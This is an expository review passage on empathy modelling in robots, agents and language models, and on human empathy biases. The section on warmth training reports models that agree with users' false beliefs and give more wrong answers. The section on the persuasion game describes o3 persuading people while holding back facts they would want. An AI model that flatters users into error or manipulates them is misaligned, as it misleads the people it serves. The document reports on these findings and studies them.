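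In the second experiment, a robot and a human shared nine batteries. The first battery an agent collected was worth 1 point to it, and each further one was worth 0.1 less. The batteries were divided most equally when w was 0.5. When w was 1, the robot hoarded batteries, and when w was 0.25, it ended up with fewer than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues separate estimating another's situation from deciding how much it should count, which the programmer does by choosing w. The experiments do little to test how well the robot reads others. The cat and the "human" both moved at random, and the researchers assumed that whatever was good or bad for the robot was also good or bad for the other two. They wrote the code for swapping places by hand, and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

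### The cook who hates spice

Projection fails when the other agent wants something different. Suppose a cook who hates spicy food has a guest who loves it. The cook can serve a chilli that is already made, or go to the trouble of making something plain.

| Dish | Value to the cook | Guest's enjoyment, as the cook imagines it | Guest's actual enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli, already made | 0 | −4 | 5 |
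| Plain dish, made specially | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A cook who gives the guest's enjoyment the same weight as their own scores the chilli at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2 and the plain dish at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The cook therefore makes the plain dish, and the guest's enjoyment is 1. A completely selfish cook would have served the chilli to save effort, and the guest's enjoyment would have been 5. In this example, any weight on the guest above one seventh leads to the worse meal. Caring more about the guest can't correct the mistake, because the cook is already trying to please them.

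The cook needs a separate model of the guest's tastes. The cook's own dislike might still be a reasonable first guess, so suppose they start with a 20% chance that the guest loves spice, and that spice lovers choose chilli over plain food 90% of the time and spice haters 10%. If the guest chooses chilli once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they love spice to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If a spice hater would enjoy each dish as much as the cook imagined, the guest's expected enjoyment is now about 2.2 for the chilli and 1.3 for the plain dish. The cook therefore serves the chilli, having changed only their estimate of what the guest likes.

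Bussmann and colleagues suggest much the same fix. They note that two people can disagree about whether a food is disgusting, and that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket when a cat would not. They suggest that a program could start by using projection to make assumptions about an unfamiliar agent, then learn from the agent's choices or from a signal that something has hurt it.

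A defender of simulation theory could reply that a good simulator imagines being a person who loves spice. That would work, but like the husband who imagines being his wife, the cook would first have to find out what the guest likes.

*EMOTE* (2023) describes a learner that translates another agent's situation into one it can judge by its own values. Each agent wanted its own pellets. The translation usually turned the learner's pellets into bare floor, since they were worthless to the other agent, and it treated the other agent's pellets as equivalent to the learner's own. A cook with this ability might value a guest's chilli as if it were the cook's own favourite pudding. It would be harder to translate a pleasure unlike any of the cook's own.

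### Agents with an adjustable amount of concern

Albarracin and colleagues built agents that predict their partner's behaviour separately from valuing the partner's welfare. They used active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions with low "expected free energy". In general this score combines how badly an action is likely to serve the agent's preferences with how little the agent would learn from it. Leaving out the learning part, the rule for an action a is:

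G_social(a) = (1 − λ) × G_self(a) + λ × G_other(a)

G_self and G_other are the agent's and its partner's expected points, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. The weight λ is the agent's concern for its partner. The researchers call it an empathy parameter, but say that it represents empathic concern and that they have not modelled affect sharing.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, the rule gives cooperation this advantage over defection:

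5λ − p − 1

An agent certain that its partner will cooperate needs λ above 0.4 to favour cooperation, but one certain that its partner will defect needs λ above only 0.2. This is because the agent loses 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator and the partner gains 3, whereas with a defector the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 4. The rule therefore makes agents more willing to help partners who exploit them than partners who cooperate.

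Each agent keeps a large set of possible profiles of its partner. A profile has four numbers: how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to the agent's earlier moves, how consistent it is, and its own λ. After every round, the program updates the profiles' weights by Bayes' rule, much as Stanley and colleagues' model did. The agent predicts the partner's next move from the weighted profiles. When the profiles disagree, it relies more on a standard prediction based on the payoffs and past play. When choosing its own move, the agent also places some value on moves likely to reveal the partner's λ.

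The researchers compared pairs of identical agents, each planning one round ahead:

| Both agents | Rounds in which both cooperate | Rounds in which both defect |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 0, with learning | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, with learning | 95% | 0% |

Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also values the partner's outcomes. This result was almost inevitable for these agents, because when λ is 0, the advantage of cooperating is −p − 1, which is negative whatever the agent predicts. Only noise or the credit for informative moves could then make the agent cooperate.

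Planning further ahead can increase cooperation. When its partner copied its previous move, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds if it planned one round ahead and in 95% if it planned two. Its concern was the same in both cases, but the longer plan included the benefit that cooperating would bring in the next round. The researchers accept that patient self-interest may sometimes partly substitute for concern.

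They also describe the benefit of learning about the partner as modest. With the partner's λ fixed at 0.7 and the agent's at 0.4, learning raised mutual cooperation from 47% to 53%. But when both had λ at 0.4, learning raised it from about 29% to 53%, a large effect for agents near the point where cooperation becomes worthwhile.

An agent with λ at 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, earning nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly, but it valued the partner's points and had no way to reduce this concern when the partner gave nothing back. The researchers suggest letting λ depend on how the partner behaves, which they have not yet tried in these experiments.

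These agents wouldn't solve the cook's problem either. They learn how a partner tends to play, but the programmers tell them how many points each outcome is worth to that partner. An agent that had to learn what its partner valued could predict every move correctly and still give the partner the wrong thing.

### Mirror-like units in a small network

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked at whether small neural networks would develop shared representations for themselves, which neither the robot nor the game-playing agents had to do. The networks were trained on a game called Frog and Toad, in which two characters hop across a landscape and lose energy on rough ground. If one runs out, neither can get far, because both have to stay on the screen. A character can give up 1 unit of energy so that its partner gains 2.

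The networks learned to choose Frog's best move by training on about six million game positions that a program had already labelled with that move. Wyrick compared each unit's average activity when neither character was in distress, when only Frog was, and when only Toad was. A unit's mirror score is the smaller of its two increases over the no-distress average, so a unit that responds to only one character's distress scores low. A network's score is the average of its units' scores.

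One network that chose the labelled move 92% of the time had four mirror-like units. The average activity of one of these units was about 0.003 when neither character was in distress, about 0.05 when only Frog was, 0.04 when only Toad was, and 0.13 when both were.

A simpler explanation than empathy is that a unit responds to any 9, the number the game uses to represent either character's distress. Such a unit would look like a mirror neuron and would respond most when there were two 9s. Wyrick regards this ambiguity as useful, because a network that can't tell the characters apart has to represent them the same way. But a network can have a common signal for "someone is stuck" without representing Toad's distress as if it were Frog's. In the training run Wyrick plots, the mirror score also peaked early and then fell while the network kept improving at the game.

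Wyrick traced three routes from distress to action. The route that depended most on mirror-like units led to a long leap, which gets Frog past rough ground but leaves Toad without help. If this counts as affect sharing, it resembles the personal distress of a listener who wants a sad phone call to end. The other two routes led to helping Toad. One used only units that distinguish the two characters. The other combined both kinds of unit, though its strongest input came from a unit that responds mainly to Toad's distress.

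Wyrick calls the third route a functional analogue of affective empathy and suggests that systems built this way might come to favour cooperation. But the network learned to help because the labels marked helping as the best move in certain positions, and helping can raise Frog's own score. A researcher could test whether the mirror-like units contribute anything by switching them off and counting how often the network still helps Toad, but the dissertation reports no such test. If the network helped just as often without them, the shared representation would be unnecessary for helping, even in a game designed to encourage it.

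## Tests of language models that learned about empathy from text

Wyrick's network learned from game positions that a program had labelled with the best move. A language model needs no such labels, because it learns by predicting the next word in human writing. Much of that writing, such as novels, diaries, advice columns and quarrels on internet forums, is about people. A model that predicts it well has learned a lot about what people feel and how others comfort them, although nobody programmed any of it.

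### What predicting the next word can teach

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "My boss sacked me by text message, and I felt humiliated." After "felt", the model gives a probability to every word it might see next. Its penalty depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came:

penalty = −ln P(actual next word)

The penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "humiliated" a probability of 1%, and about 1.6 if it gave 20%. An algorithm then adjusts the model's settings slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text.

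Some patterns that lower the training penalty concern only wording, such as the tendency of unpleasant words to follow "sacked". But if the narrator wrote two pages earlier that she had hated the job for years, "relieved" becomes more likely. A model that keeps track of what she wanted will predict this better than one that relies only on the word "sacked". Training therefore favours anything that functions like an appraisal or an intuitive theory, but simpler patterns may provide most of the same benefit.

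The text also mixes three standards. Diaries contain people's reports of their own states, gossip contains guesses about other people's states, and advice columns contain moral verdicts. Delphi's makers chose verdicts as their standard, but a model trained on all kinds of text learns from all three.

Some people interpret the results as evidence that a language model has a usable model of minds, which connects beliefs, desires and actions and works in unfamiliar situations. Others think it has learned patterns of wording that give the right answer when a question resembles the training text. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "causal" from "associative" theory of mind in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Both interpretations predict good answers to familiar questions, so the most useful tests are those where they predict different results.

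### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box without her seeing, and the test-taker must predict where she will look for it. Michal Kosinski reported that large language models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4, could solve written problems of this kind. Tomer Ullman found that models gave wrong answers after trivial changes to the problems, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see what was inside. James Strachan and colleagues then gave models and people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but had trouble recognising a faux pas.

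Newer models have replaced the ones in this dispute, but better scores on the same kind of question wouldn't have settled it. As Moore and colleagues point out, anyone can get Sally's case right with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which makes no reference to beliefs.

### Whether GPT-4o's answers fit together

A theory of mind should make it possible to predict actions from beliefs and desires, and to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single theory that does both. They used the May 2024 version and mostly compared its answers with one another rather than with people's.

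In their first scenario, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked which container he would open. They treated the probabilities it gave to the words "box" and "basket" as its prediction.

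The walk is worth it only if he thinks the box contains nothing but the fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a program that took account of his beliefs, his desires and the walk than with programs that left some of these out. This is a fairly easy test, because the full program answers "box" in 85% of cases, and a program that always answered "box" would also do well. But GPT-4o agreed more with the full program than with that one, so it wasn't just naming the nearer container.

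The second scenario applies the same logic to a film festival, where a visitor can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the wait replaces the walk. Every case has a counterpart in the fruit scenario, so a general theory should give matching answers. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers in one scenario predicted its answers in the other.

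| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the scenarios |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants, together | 0.39 |

The comparison may be a little unfair, because fifty steps is a short walk and 85 extra minutes is a long wait. An observer following the softmax rule should make different predictions when the effort or time required differs. But that difference hardly explains why inferences about beliefs carried over so much better than inferences about desires.

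The last test compared GPT-4o's predictions and inferences within each scenario. Suppose GPT-4o gives a 90% chance that someone who likes only oranges will go to the basket, and a 10% chance that someone who likes only apples will. If both tastes are equally common and the character goes to the basket, Bayes' rule puts the chance that he likes only oranges at 90%. An observer who gives a different answer isn't using the same theory for prediction and inference. In a more lenient check, the researchers gave GPT-4o the belief or desire it had inferred from an action and tested whether it now predicted that action. A consistent observer should score close to perfectly on both checks, but GPT-4o didn't in either scenario.

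GPT-4o's predictions partly matched its inferences, so Muchovej and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are unrelated. They also report no human scores on these checks, and people may contradict themselves too. Still, the results are good evidence that GPT-4o had no single, general theory of mind. The researchers tested no other model. They expect others to perform similarly but accept that a later one might develop such a theory.

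### Playing against an opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had newer models play games in which players do better if they work out what an opponent is thinking. They collected choices from GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model between August and October 2025.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own past choices would affect the employee's expectations. People scored an average of 0.545 a round and GPT-5 scored 0.533, too small a difference to be reliable. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round and scored 0.359. GPT-4.1 did much the same and scored 0.371.

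The researchers then asked the other three models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. All three scores rose, GPT-4.1's to 0.556 and DeepSeek's to 0.502. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. The higher scores therefore may not mean that all three models had started to think about the employer. DeepSeek may have gained mainly because it no longer made the same move every time.

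The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z replacing the usual names so that the models couldn't rely on familiar wording. The opponents were programs, the simplest of which didn't reason about the player at all, while the most sophisticated took into account the player's reasoning about it. GPT-5 beat the human average against every opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse.

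Memorised phrases cannot easily explain these results, but GPT-5 also had advantages unrelated to understanding minds. Each prompt listed the last 10 rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The opponents also followed fixed rules, so a player could win by finding the pattern in a list of letters, without attributing beliefs to the opponent. Sohail and colleagues fitted models of strategic reasoning to the choices, and the best-fitting model for GPT-5 assumed several layers of reasoning about the opponent. A good fit shows that the choices are consistent with such reasoning, but another process could have produced them.

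### A target who answers only when asked

In both games the player could see the opponent's choices. Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in a game where the player sometimes had to ask for information. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different proposal if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to know what the target values and already knows.

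In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. o3 did very well when it could see the target's values and knowledge on the screen, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. People did moderately well in both versions. o3 could use facts about another mind, but it apparently couldn't plan the conversation needed to get them. This matters for empathy because Eyal and colleagues found that people become more accurate about each other by asking.

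The result changed in two further experiments, where people played the target and o3 persuaded more of them than human persuaders did. This advantage was statistically reliable only when o3 could see the targets' values and knowledge. Moore and colleagues suggest that people respond to rhetoric, which the program ignored. A chatbot may therefore persuade someone while knowing very little about their mind. The game also rewards a persuader for holding back facts the target would want to know, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of concern for the target. The experiments didn't include GPT-5 or any later model.

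### Emotions that the storytellers reported

For emotions, researchers can compare a model's answers with what the person said they felt. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent event that had affected them emotionally. The storytellers explained how they had appraised it: how much it mattered, how certain things were, whether it suited their goals, how much control they had and who was responsible. They then rated the event on 22 more specific scales and chose as many words as they liked for their emotions. For 500 of the stories, five strangers each read the text and answered the same questions as they thought the storyteller would.

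Six models did the same task. Two were recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other four were smaller open models, two with extra training on counselling or emotion data. The table compares the commercial models with the strangers. Lower error is better. The match with the storyteller's emotion words is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Observer | Error on appraisal ratings | Match on negative emotions | Match on positive emotions |
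|---|---|---|---|
| Human strangers | 0.389 | 0.564 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.639 | 0.490 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.630 | 0.556 |

The models were better than strangers at negative emotions and worse at positive ones, often missing hope and gratitude. The weakness with positive emotions depends partly on the scoring. The table averages the match over stories, but when Sun and colleagues pooled all the words first, the strangers scored 0.525, Claude 0.535 and GPT-5.2 0.517. The models' lead on the ratings may also depend partly on the scoring, because the error measure gives large misses extra weight and so favours cautious answers near the middle of the scale. The strangers were paid volunteers who had never met the person they were reading about, and a close friend might have done much better.

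When Sun and colleagues also gave the models the storyteller's own explanation of how she had appraised the event, every model's appraisal ratings improved. When they added an explanation that the model itself had written, most models got worse. GPT-5.2's match on negative emotions fell by 0.103 and Claude's by 0.055, and the researchers noticed that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion. As with the husband who imagines being his wife, more thinking about the same facts didn't help.

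Another experiment replaced the storyteller's explanation with a stranger's in cases where the two had judged the event in opposite ways. If a model uses appraisals, its ratings should move in the same direction as the people's. The ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and one of the open models, Qwen 3.5, mostly moved that way. Those of EmoLLaMa, an older model with extra training on emotion data, hardly changed, even though its written explanations had shared more words and phrases with the storytellers' than any other model's. EmoLLaMa had apparently learned how people write about their appraisals but not how to use appraisals in its ratings.

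The storytellers' explanations include a lot about how they felt, so a model could also respond to their tone. The stories may also be easier for a language model to read than ones people wrote alone, because GPT-4o helped put them together from the storytellers' answers.

### One event and two feelings

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tests language models on 1,000 scenes in which one event makes one person feel good and another feel bad. An unexpected snow day, for instance, delights children and dismays parents who have to arrange childcare. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes, drawing on posts from an internet forum about personal conflicts, and the researchers banned about 70 words and phrases that reveal feelings, such as "happy" and "frowns". A model taking the test had to choose one of five emotions for each person, given whether the correct one was positive or negative.

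The best of seven language models, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100. The two people who had labelled the scenes scored 93.0, but that figure is inflated because they had settled their disagreements by discussion, and the researchers scored their original answers against the labels they had agreed on. GPT-5.5 chose "relief" in 96% of the cases where relief was right, but fewer than half of its "relief" answers were correct. It recognised joy only 20% of the time. The characters are fictional, so the test measures agreement with two careful readers.

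Older programs trained to label the emotion in short online comments did far worse. One scored 79.6 on comments like those it had trained on and 29.0 on these scenes. Bommana and colleagues think the programs struggled to assign each feeling to the right person. The missing emotion words could also explain much of the drop, because each program had to choose only among positive emotions for one person and only among negative ones for the other.

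*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* gives a similar example from Split or Steal and two other dilemmas. It tested three small open models and OpenAI's o3-mini, all now out of date. When the text described a result as unfair, Google's Gemma gave high ratings for anger whatever the players had done, while a reader who had followed the game would have considered their choices.

### A model of minds, or regularities of wording

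The emotion-labelling programs, EmoLLaMa and Gemma fit the second reading well. The evidence on the large commercial models is more mixed. GPT-5's success with meaningless letters and Claude's response to changed appraisals suggest that these models do more than match phrases. But o3 failed to find out what a target wanted, which matters because a usable model of minds should indicate which facts are missing.

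GPT-4o's results suggest something between the two readings. Muchovej and colleagues considered whether it had several narrow theories, one for fetching fruit and another for choosing films, each of which worked fairly well in its own setting. They rejected this because GPT-4o's predictions and inferences didn't fit together even within one scenario. But its beliefs about beliefs carried over well between the two scenarios, which is hard to explain if it had learned nothing general.

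Examining a model's internal activity could tell researchers more than asking it further questions. Sohail and colleagues cite research on open models that found activity patterns linked to representing another person's perspective, with more of these patterns in larger models. Researchers outside the companies can't examine GPT-5 or Claude this way. To test whether even an open model uses these patterns to judge people, researchers would have to disrupt them and see whether those judgements changed while the model's other abilities stayed the same.

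In practice, a model that relies on wording will tend to fail in unusual cases, such as when a sacked employee is delighted. Its users would get little warning of this from a high average score on typical stories.

### Recognising a supportive reply

A model can also judge what other people write to someone in distress. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and the other tried to help. Three experts, a larger group of online workers and three models answered the 21 questions in four rating schemes, such as whether the reply gave unwanted advice or encouraged the other person to say more. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which is current.

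Kumar and colleagues first measured how well the experts agreed with each other, rather than assuming that any one answer was correct. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts' median over the 21 questions was 0.58. Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the online workers agreed with the experts less. Gemini and the experts also tended to have trouble with the same questions.

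This doesn't quite make Gemini the equal of an expert. The researchers compared each expert with one other expert, but compared Gemini with the middle answer of all three experts. The middle answer is easier to agree with because one person's odd judgement affects it less.

The experts agreed closely when a question concerned something visible in the text. Their agreement was 0.77 for practical advice and 0.76 for attempts to explore the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. A program that has learned from text should do well on the visible features under either reading, so we can't use these results to choose between them. The results also don't show whether a reply made anyone feel better, and in one of the four sets of conversations the partner who described the problem wasn't human.

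Models that agree with experts could still be useful for checking chatbots on a large scale. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that the support given by language models varies between demographic groups, and few organisations could pay experts to read enough conversations to catch this.

### People rate AI replies higher but choose human ones

The people who receive the replies can also judge them. In experiments described in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), people rated empathetic messages from AI as better than those from humans, yet preferred to get theirs from a human. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* reports four studies with 691 participants. They chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox customers reject the help they say they prefer*, which identifies the AI as ChatGPT but doesn't give the version.

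Some participants imagined situations such as a rejected marriage proposal, and others described their own problems. They chose a source, read its reply, and rated how empathetic it was and how heard they felt. Even trained crisis responders usually scored lower than the AI. However, *Do people want empathy from AI?* explains that people rated a reply from the source they had chosen, so the high scores for AI come from occasions when someone had wanted an AI reply. Those who avoided AI might have been harder to please.

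One explanation for the preference is that empathy takes effort for people, so a friend who writes a thoughtful message shows that the recipient is worth the trouble. AI makes no such effort, yet participants rated its replies as more effortful. The researchers aren't sure whether participants meant this literally or were judging the replies as if a person had written them.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, concludes that AI's wording gets higher ratings, but that people rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. Harvard D3 summarises an experiment that separated the parts of empathy. Replies that showed understanding scored almost the same whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, while replies that expressed shared feeling or care scored higher when people thought the writer was human. Readers seem more willing to accept that a machine understands them than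 that it feels with them or cares.

### Training a model to sound warm

Companies that want a comforting chatbot can train it to sound more caring. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models from 2024 this way: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5. They collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained the models on the new versions. To measure warmth, they calculated how much more likely a text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

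They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. In one analysis, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the original models' on plain questions, and 11.9 points higher when the user also said they were sad.

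The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models agreed with these beliefs more often than the original models did, and their error rate was 11 percentage points higher.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the problem. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, they made about as many errors as before, or fewer. Instructing those two models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than warmth training, but a similar one.

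Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If warm words and agreement occur together in human writing, a model that learns to produce more of one may also produce more of the other. This fits an explanation based on wording, but a model that understood the user's wish for comfort could behave the same way.

Either way, the training didn't produce empathic concern. Someone who cared about a frightened patient would want her to have the right medical answer, and would correct her gently if she were wrong. The researchers trained the models only to imitate replies written in a warmer style. They didn't test newer models, and companies may use other methods that better separate kindness from agreement.

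## Experiments on whom people empathise with

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people empathise more with some people than with others. A nurse, for example, may care more about one frightened patient than about the next. A program that accurately copied human empathy would copy these preferences too.

### One child on a waiting list

The best-known demonstration is *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995). Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for a drug that would make her life more comfortable. The researchers asked half to imagine how she felt and the other half to stay objective. Everyone could then move her into a group that would get help at once, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. About three quarters of those who had imagined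 her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of the others.

In a companion experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned tasks to workers. Those who had imagined the feelings of a worker in trouble were more likely to favour her over the others. Afterwards, they agreed with the other participants that such favouritism was less fair and less moral.

These comparisons don't show how much difference imagining someone's feelings makes by itself. The instruction to stay objective may have made people less sympathetic to Sheri than they would normally be, so the result for listeners given no instructions might lie anywhere between the two figures. Participants also heard nothing from the other children. *Not by empathy alone*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that favouring Sheri is lopsided empathy, and that people wouldn't do it if they also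 empathised with everyone else in the queue. Even if so, a participant who felt equally for every child would still need some other reason, such as the length of the wait, to decide who should go first.

### Named victims and statistics

Participants knew Sheri's name and had heard her voice, but they knew the children ahead of her only as entries on a list. The identifiable-victim effect is a supposed tendency to give more to a specific person than to unidentified people in the same need. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, reported this effect even when donors learned nothing about the victim. People gave more to a charity that had already picked a family to help than to one that was about to pick a family from the same list.

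In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for a survey and invited them to give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that identifying details such as a picture raised donations for one sick child but made essentially no difference for a group of eight.

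Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley that combined 41 results from 22 experiments. The average correlation was only 0.05, so identifying the victim accounted for 0.25% of the variation in how people responded. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same experiments, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated the average correlation at 0.002. They also ran their own version of the 2007 experiment and found no effect.

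Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans, more than ten times the original number. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. They read that a $500,000 drug would save the child or children, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. They offered about $3 on average, and neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a reliable difference. The $5 limit could have hidden an effect, because many people offered the full amount. Kogut and Ritov had let participants name any sum.

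Even without the effect, the answers are odd, because people offered about as much to save one child as to save eight, when the same $500,000 would save either the one or the eight. Majumder and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the principle that bigger problems deserve more resources.

Some AI researchers still take the effect for granted. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether language models can find what biases readers of a news story. It includes a definition in which a single named victim produces "a far stronger emotional response" than statistics do. Journalists certainly use named victims to move readers, and a model can learn to spot this, but a high score on the test wouldn't be evidence that the technique works on readers.

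### Members of other groups

The evidence that people respond less to outsiders has held up better. Majumder and colleagues told some participants that the named child was Russian and others that the child was American. Participants offered less money for the Russian child and reported less concern and distress. The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for money and concern and a fifth for distress. A named child of unstated nationality got about as much as the American one, probably because the researchers had used common American names.

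Zaki (2017), in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, reviews findings that empathy weakens across differences of race, politics and age, and even between groups that researchers have just made up. A history of conflict can't explain the weakening there. Mina Cikara and colleagues have studied people who take pleasure in outsiders' pain, which differs from indifference and may need a different remedy.

Brain scans show a similar gap. In 2009, Xiaojing Xu and colleagues showed Chinese and white participants videos of a needle pricking a face. Part of the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the areas in Tania Singer's experiment, responded less when the face was that of someone from the other racial group. This may be because participants paid less attention to those faces.

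Empathy for one outsider can improve people's attitude to the whole group. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997), in *Empathy and Attitudes*, led participants to empathise with a young woman with AIDS or with a homeless man. The participants then felt more positive about people with AIDS or about the homeless. However, according to an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people who feel empathy for members of another group may still not treat that group any better.

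### Language models in the role of a group member

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether language models have a similar empathy gap. The researchers used 6,050 short accounts of events, such as receiving dozens of job rejections, each with the emotion the writer had reported. Each prompt gave the model an identity, as in "You are a white person", and attributed the account to someone with the same or a different identity. The model then rated how strongly that person had felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions, and the researchers tried seven versions of the prompt.

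The gap score is the average rating when reader and writer belong to the same group, minus the average when they don't, divided by the standard deviation of the average ratings for all pairs. Across all prompts and identities, it averaged 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B and 0.77 for Mistral-7B, which are small models, and 0.13 for the mid-sized Llama-3.1-70B. All four are open models from 2024.

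The scores make the gaps look more alike than they are, because some models' ratings hardly changed with the identities. Multiplying each score by its standard deviation gives the gap in points on the 100-point scale. The table gives these gaps for the three smaller models with the basic prompt.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
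| Qwen-2-7B | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B has a gap that would matter much in practice. Its gap score usually rose when Hou and colleagues told it to play the role strictly, and for nationality it went from 2.40 to as high as 3.78. With the basic prompt, it gave its lowest average rating for any pair of nationalities when it played a person from Palestine and the writer was supposedly from Israel. This suggests that the model had learned something about real conflicts. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same accounts, so nobody knows whether the model copied a human gap or exaggerated one. They treat the ratings as a rough stand-in for empathy and don't claim that the models empathise with anybody.

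### Predicting people and deciding whom to help

A writer's sadness about her job rejections doesn't depend on who reads about them later, so a rating of her sadness that changes with the reader's identity can't always match her own report. The rating may still predict exactly what those readers will think. Observers respond less to outsiders, so a program that fitted their responses perfectly would have to reproduce that difference.

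Such a program could help a mediator plan a meeting between two communities, for example by predicting that each was likely to underestimate the other's grief. But a relief agency that used the same predictions to share out blankets would send fewer to people unlike the observers.

Suppose observers give a weight of 0.6 to the welfare of someone in their own group and 0.4 to an outsider's. They have one dose of a medicine, which would do the insider 8 units of good and the outsider 10. The weighted benefit is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for the insider and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the outsider, so the observers treat the insider. A program fitted to their choices would predict this correctly. If it also controlled the medicine, it would give the dose to the patient who would benefit less, and more data from the same observers would not correct this.

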